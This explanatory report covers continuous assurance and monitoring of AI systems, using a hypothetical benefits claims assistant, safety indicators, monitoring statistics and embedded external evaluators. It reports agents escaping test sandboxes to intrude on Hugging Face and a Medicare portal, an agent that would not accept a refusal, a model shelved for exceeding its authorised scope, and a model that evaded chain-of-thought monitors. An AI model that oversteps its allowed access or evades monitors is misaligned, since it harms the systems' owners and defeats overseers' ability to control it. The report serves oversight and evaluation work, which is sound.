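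On 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister introduced a new error by stating that there was no evidence that anyone had accessed "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". This was right about patients, but OpenAI, which caused the intrusion, had said in an email eight days earlier that the model read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. An official who read only the briefing would therefore have thought the intrusion was less serious than OpenAI had reported.

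In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into AI-related cyber risks. Officials are to consider deadlines for reporting AI-related cyber incidents, but the review did not create a new duty to report them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents had failed in the same way, but this time OpenAI found the problem and shelved the model before customers had it.

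The clearest difference from the GPT-4o update is that this time OpenAI acted on the problem. In 2025 some testers had also sensed a problem before release, but OpenAI had no agreed test for it and released the update anyway. By September 2026 the company had spent the summer investigating agents that exceeded their limits, so it knew what to look for. The shelving is good evidence that testing can catch a fault the developer already understands, but weaker evidence that it can catch unfamiliar ones, because nobody knows how many the same tests missed.

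The decision also did not remove the danger of harm during testing, since OpenAI had never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the false statements came to light

The delays below run from the first known failure to its discovery, unless the table states otherwise.

| Case | Statement or assumption that proved false | Who found out, and how | Delay |
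|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | The AUC was 0.76 to 0.83 | University researchers, by testing it on hospital records | About 2½ years from the first patients in the study to publication |
| GPT-4o update | The model would not flatter users | Users, in ordinary conversations | About 2 days after full release |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents could not reach the internet or one another | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI traced it after a security alert | 55 days until OpenAI made the connection, though one team had seen signs in May |
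| Anthropic, first three incidents | The model had no internet access | Anthropic, by searching old test records | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | The same | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About 7 months |
| Medicare portal | The agent would accept a refusal | OpenAI, by searching old training and test runs | Up to 54 days, plus at least 29 to tell the government |
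| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model would stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI, in internal tests | Found before public release |

Most of these statements were wrong from the start, so the age of the document was not the problem, as with Microsoft's security plan. Epic's figure did not fit Michigan's patients when the hospital began using the model, and Anthropic's test machines had an internet connection when, according to the instructions, they had none.

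The discoveries of the three agent incidents were linked. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and OpenAI's later disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI then searched its own and found the Medicare intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other two incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. Finding several cases in one summer therefore does not show that such incidents had suddenly become more common.

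The public also sees only some of what the companies find. OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki forum because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers documented it, and Fortune (2026) reported that others had found traces of the same agents on a chemistry wiki and on text-sharing sites. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

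Nobody can calculate from these cases how often documents about AI systems are wrong. The nearest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's first review, which found 6 affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure counts only known break-ins, so it leaves out runs in which the instructions were false but the model didn't use the connection. The search also missed the January incident. The delays leave out any failure that nobody has yet found.

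The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably judged that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic "do not establish an industry pattern" but did show that the risk was real. A single break-in disproves a claim that a test environment is sealed, and two leading developers went on believing such claims for weeks or months after they had become false. The cases are much weaker evidence about products in public use, because both companies had removed safeguards for their cybersecurity tests. Both say the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour.

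None of the six cases involves an AI system that a government had authorised for its own use. An official deciding whether to authorise the benefits agency's assistant could reasonably ask its supplier who had tested each stated limit and when, but could not use these cases to estimate how likely a particular limit is to fail.

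## What would continuous assurance of an AI system catch, and what would it miss?

If a supplier tells the benefits agency that it tested a limit on the assistant in March, the agency knows only that the limit held then. Under continuous assurance, people keep testing the claims about a system while it runs, and they must act when a claim fails. Engineers have developed this method most fully for self-driving vehicles.

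### Indicators from self-driving vehicles

The engineer Philip Koopman was the main technical author of UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. The standard requires manufacturers to attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to claims in the safety case. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold. If a measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and the manufacturer has to investigate the cause.

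Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish "lagging" from "leading" safety performance indicators (SPIs). A lagging SPI counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while a leading SPI counts warning signs, such as emergency systems switching on unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not let manufacturers rely on lagging SPIs alone, because somebody might have to be hurt before anyone learned that the safety case was wrong. Manufacturers must also link each measurement to the version of the system that produced it.

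Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, give the example of automated trucks that drive between depots. The trucks cannot cope with heavy snow, so the safety case has to claim that they will recognise it and stop safely. One safety performance indicator (SPI) is how often a truck fails to detect snow. If that figure crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the threshold rested on a poor assumption and reset it, or they may have to change the sensors or restrict where the trucks drive, and then rewrite that part of the argument. Loba and colleagues worked through the example on paper and did not try it on a fleet.

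Resetting a threshold can be right, especially early on, when engineers have little data. But a team that relaxes the threshold after every breach is no longer effectively monitoring the system. An agency could require the team to record its reasons for each change and get approval from someone who is not responsible for keeping the system in service.

The operator needs another source, such as weather records, to count the snowfalls that a truck missed. Somebody who knows the benefit rules has to decide which of the claims assistant's answers were wrong. This is harder than counting collisions, because a claimant who gets bad advice may never find out.

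### Indicators for the claims assistant

The agency could give each important claim about the assistant an indicator, a threshold, an owner and a required action. The figures here are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | Breached by | Owner | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers benefit questions correctly | Correct answers to 500 test questions | Less than 97 per cent | Head of benefits policy | Keep the previous version in service |
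| The running system is the one the agency tested | Nightly comparison of the model version, system prompt and tools with the tested list | Any difference | Lead engineer | Restore the tested version |
| The assistant changes bank details only on the right claim | Wrong changes that staff confirm | One | Head of payments | Withdraw its permission to change bank details the same day |
| The assistant understands which bank details to change | Changes that claimants cancel at the confirmation screen | More than 5 in 1,000 in a week | Head of payments | Review the cancelled changes within two days |
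| Reviewers notice wrong answers | Planted errors that reviewers find | Less than 80 per cent | Internal audit | Retrain the reviewers and recheck the past month's sample |

Cancelled bank changes are a leading indicator, because the claimant has caught the mistake before any money moves, while confirmed wrong changes are a lagging indicator.

The team reruns the 500 questions whenever somebody changes the model, the system prompt or a tool, and keeps some of the questions secret from the supplier. Reviewers also read a random sample of real conversations to find problems that the questions do not cover.

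### Indicators on the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues present the reasoning behind SPIs as a separate safety argument. Its top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid for the product's whole life. This is true only if the manufacturer chooses enough good indicators, collects and analyses breaches in time, and responds effectively.

The paper lists 11 possible defeaters, or reasons its argument could fail. A vehicle on public roads may be too complex for any set of indicators to cover. A claim can be false while its indicator stays within the limit, and a large safety case contains more claims than anyone can measure. Even a correct warning may come too late for the team to prevent harm.

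To find out whether these doubts are coming true, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the ordinary ones are working. Five of them would apply to the claims service like this:

| What the meta-SPI detects | Example in the claims service | What the agency should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without any earlier warning from the detailed indicators | A thief receives a payment while every indicator is within its limit | It is measuring the wrong things |
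| A repeat breach before staff have analysed the last one | More cancelled bank changes arrive while staff are still reviewing the first batch | The team is overloaded, and the assistant needs restrictions now |
| A breach that nobody can explain | Accuracy falls to 95 per cent for no clear reason | It needs better tools for finding causes |
| Further breaches after a repair | Accuracy falls again after the team rewrites the system prompt | The repair did not work |
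| Further breaches after a restriction | Errors continue after the agency limits the assistant to simple questions | It needs tighter restrictions, or should take the assistant out of service |

The check for overload is probably the most useful, because the team needs only the dates of each breach and each completed analysis, and the check can reveal a problem before anyone is harmed. The check for harm without warning is a lagging indicator. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set as incomplete and had not yet validated it, so it is more useful to an agency as a list of questions than as evidence that SPIs prevent harm.

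### Rules that software can apply

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, whose work on OSCAL appeared earlier, propose 16 extra properties that would let software apply rules about AI. A failed check could then block a release, which a table in a document does not do. For the claim about correct answers, the agency would enter the metric, the comparison ("at least"), the threshold (0.97) and the severity. It would also specify when the rule applies, such as before release, in live use or both, and whether a failure should block the system, send a warning or only be logged.

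Other properties record which risk the rule addresses and why its author thinks the threshold is defensible. An auditor could then ask whether 97 per cent was chosen deliberately or was just the score the model got. None of the 16 properties records an owner, though OSCAL already lets authors list the people responsible for a control.

In the credit-scoring trial, the software correctly flagged the disparity between age groups, but the researchers then adjusted the training to treat men and women more equally. After the adjustment, the gap between men and women was 1.2 percentage points, well within the limit of 10. The age disparity remained because the adjustment did not address it. The software would have stopped the training if the researchers had set the age rule to "block".

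They also tried the software on a model for marking 105 structures in body scans, which somebody else had trained. This is closer to the position of an agency that buys a model. But they have not yet tested the method on language models.

Indicators can also look healthy because the results come from a model that is no longer in use. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with RepoAudit, an AI tool that searches code for bugs. A company that uses such a tool to block unsafe releases needs to know whether the tool is still reliable.

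The researchers ran RepoAudit 40 times with each of two OpenAI models on one small set of test code, and stored all 80 results with details of the set-up that produced them. A separate program used these results to assess whether a team could still rely on the tool. The program averages the results for each test and combines the averages using agreed weights, but the tool fails the whole assessment if it fails any mandatory test. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.4 with equal weights average 0.8, which might be high enough overall, but the tool would still fail if the third test was mandatory and its minimum score was above 0.4.

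When the researchers changed the model, the program stopped counting the old results and reported "inconclusive". When they kept the results but applied a stricter policy, the verdict changed from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". A new verdict took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one case and 1.62 seconds for 1,000, within the 5-second limit they had set beforehand.

Those times exclude running the tool to get new evidence, which is the slow part. The 1,000 cases were also copies of a single set of results, and the experiment did not test whether RepoAudit finds bugs accurately. The "inconclusive" verdict is more valuable than the speed. The morning after a supplier replaced the assistant's model, the agency's dashboard would show "inconclusive" instead of last month's 98 per cent. The agency's policy would determine whether to hold the new version back or allow it as a recorded exception.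 This works only if the agency can detect the change, and Lupo and colleagues warn that suppliers can replace a model without changing its name.

### Half a million conversations a day

Suppose the assistant handles 500,000 conversations a day. Before launch, the agency ran 3,000 tests for one serious failure, telling claimants to give up benefits they are entitled to, and the assistant passed every test.

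If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95 per cent upper bound. At 500,000 conversations a day, that rate means 500 failures a day. The agency would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000. Even then, the result would apply to real use only if the test questions resembled what claimants ask.

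Now suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 conversations, or five failures a day. The agency uses an automated monitor, probably another AI model, to read every conversation. The monitor flags 80 per cent of real failures (its recall), so it catches four a day. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, which adds about 500 false alarms. About one alert in 126 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, the agency needs about six people working seven hours a day to find those four failures.

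It could save money by reviewing a random 1 per cent of conversations. With the same recall, it would catch 5 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.04 failures a day, or an average of one every 25 days. About 125 failures would happen in 25 days, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the reviewers would find none of them.

Sampling works much better for common mistakes. If the assistant misstated a rule in one in 200 conversations, the daily sample of 5,000 would contain about 25 examples, and reviewers would find about 20 of them on the first day.

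The agency also needs to count confirmed failures, not just alerts. If a new model version made the serious failure ten times as common, the monitor would catch 40 a day instead of four. Total alerts would rise only from 504 to about 540, which could easily pass for daily variation. Staff would notice the change only if they were reviewing the alerts.

### Harm before the alert

When the monitor catches bad advice, the agency can ring the claimant and correct it. But it may be too late to recover a payment sent to a thief, and nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, so actions like these have to be checked beforehand.

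The agency could hold every flagged bank change until a clerk had looked at it. With 10,000 changes a day and the same false-alarm rate, about ten honest claimants a day would have to wait, which seems acceptable. But one in five wrong changes would still go through. If even one wrong change would be intolerable, the agency should not let the assistant change bank details at all.

Other harm goes unnoticed because nobody measures it, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The claims assistant might answer every test question correctly and stay within the limit for every indicator in the agency's table, yet discourage people with poor English from applying. Reviewers are more likely to notice this if they read some conversations without a checklist, talk to advice charities, and look at who starts a claim and gives up.

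Researchers who test AI models describe similar limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much from tests about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex.

A correct alert doesn't help if staff ignore it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they let the ExploitGym test continue. With 125 false alarms for every real failure, reviewers will soon expect each new alert to be false. The agency could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more failures.

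### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Sampling real conversations partly avoids the problem of models that recognise tests, because no test is taking place. A model could still behave differently if it expected monitoring. Developers have tried to deal with this by monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If an agent writes that it plans to get round a restriction, a monitor can raise an alert even if the final answer looks normal.

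This method has become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease". Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes avoided detection when researchers told it to.

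OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it pushed the model to evade the monitors. It also found that Astra respected security limits better than the older model did. The findings are therefore not evidence that Astra hides its intentions from ordinary customers, but they are a good reason not to assume that a monitor will have the same recall on a new model as on the old one.

They also make other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If the monitor relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of that fall could be because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

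Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared other companies would copy and extend one of its design choices until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check a model's behaviour that do not depend on its written reasoning.

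### Checking the monitors

OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model can operate tools. This covers far more than a 1 per cent sample, but the company decides what its monitors look for and what it tells customers. Outside testers have faced similar limits. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR disclosed these terms, but readers could not tell whether the company had changed anything important.

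A customer can check some monitoring without the developer's help. The benefits agency could plant 100 known failures among real conversations and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80, it probably catches between 71 and 87 per cent of failures of that kind. FedRAMP's assessors do something similar when they repeat a cloud provider's security checks. But testers can only plant failures they have thought of.

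Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a broader check. Staff from Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors again.

Carroll proposes automated AI red teams that would attack a government system throughout its life, starting once it met its most important controls. This testing would replace much of the checklist for the remaining controls. Carroll warns that staff may trust the results too readily, and that the agency would need safeguards to stop the red team's agents from turning against the system. An agency should take the second warning seriously, because OpenAI's test agents did real damage in July 2026.

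### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see models mostly after they were finished. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they could not have caught the Hugging Face incident with that access, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo and others want evaluators to work inside AI companies, where they can examine training, internal use and the monitoring systems.

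In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about topics such as customer data and model design.

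Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

These terms followed a dispute over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

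OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there. They will test four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

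This is close to the design that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends, a safety case in which an outsider tests each claim. METR will search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. If it finds any, OpenAI will learn about failures it could not have found from its alerts alone.

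Goodfire has a different job, which is to analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme and approves of the choice of evaluators, but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

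In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, similarly complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

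Access to employees matters because they may know about a problem before it appears in any report. An evaluator who could talk freely to the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 might have realised what this meant. Under its new agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may disclose that refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

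### Authority to suspend use

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can publish a damning report, but it cannot stop Anthropic from training or selling a model. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is also voluntary.

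The Decoder reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified outsiders to test models for four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

An authorising official can already withdraw a system from government use, but may be reluctant to do so. Carroll suggests rules that automatically remove systems whose owners fail to deal with known weaknesses. Such a rule might have forced the personnel office to act in 2014. It could also cut people off from a service they need, perhaps because of a faulty measurement.

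The benefits agency can reduce that danger by preparing steps short of a full shutdown. If a wrong bank change gets through, the head of payments withdraws the assistant's permission to change bank details but lets it keep answering questions. If a new model gives bad advice, the lead engineer restores the previous version. The agency shuts the assistant down only if these steps fail. Staff on night duty need the authority to take each step without waiting for a meeting. The agency also needs a contract that keeps the previous version available, and a plan for the phone lines, because its clerks could not handle the assistant's 500,000 conversations a day.
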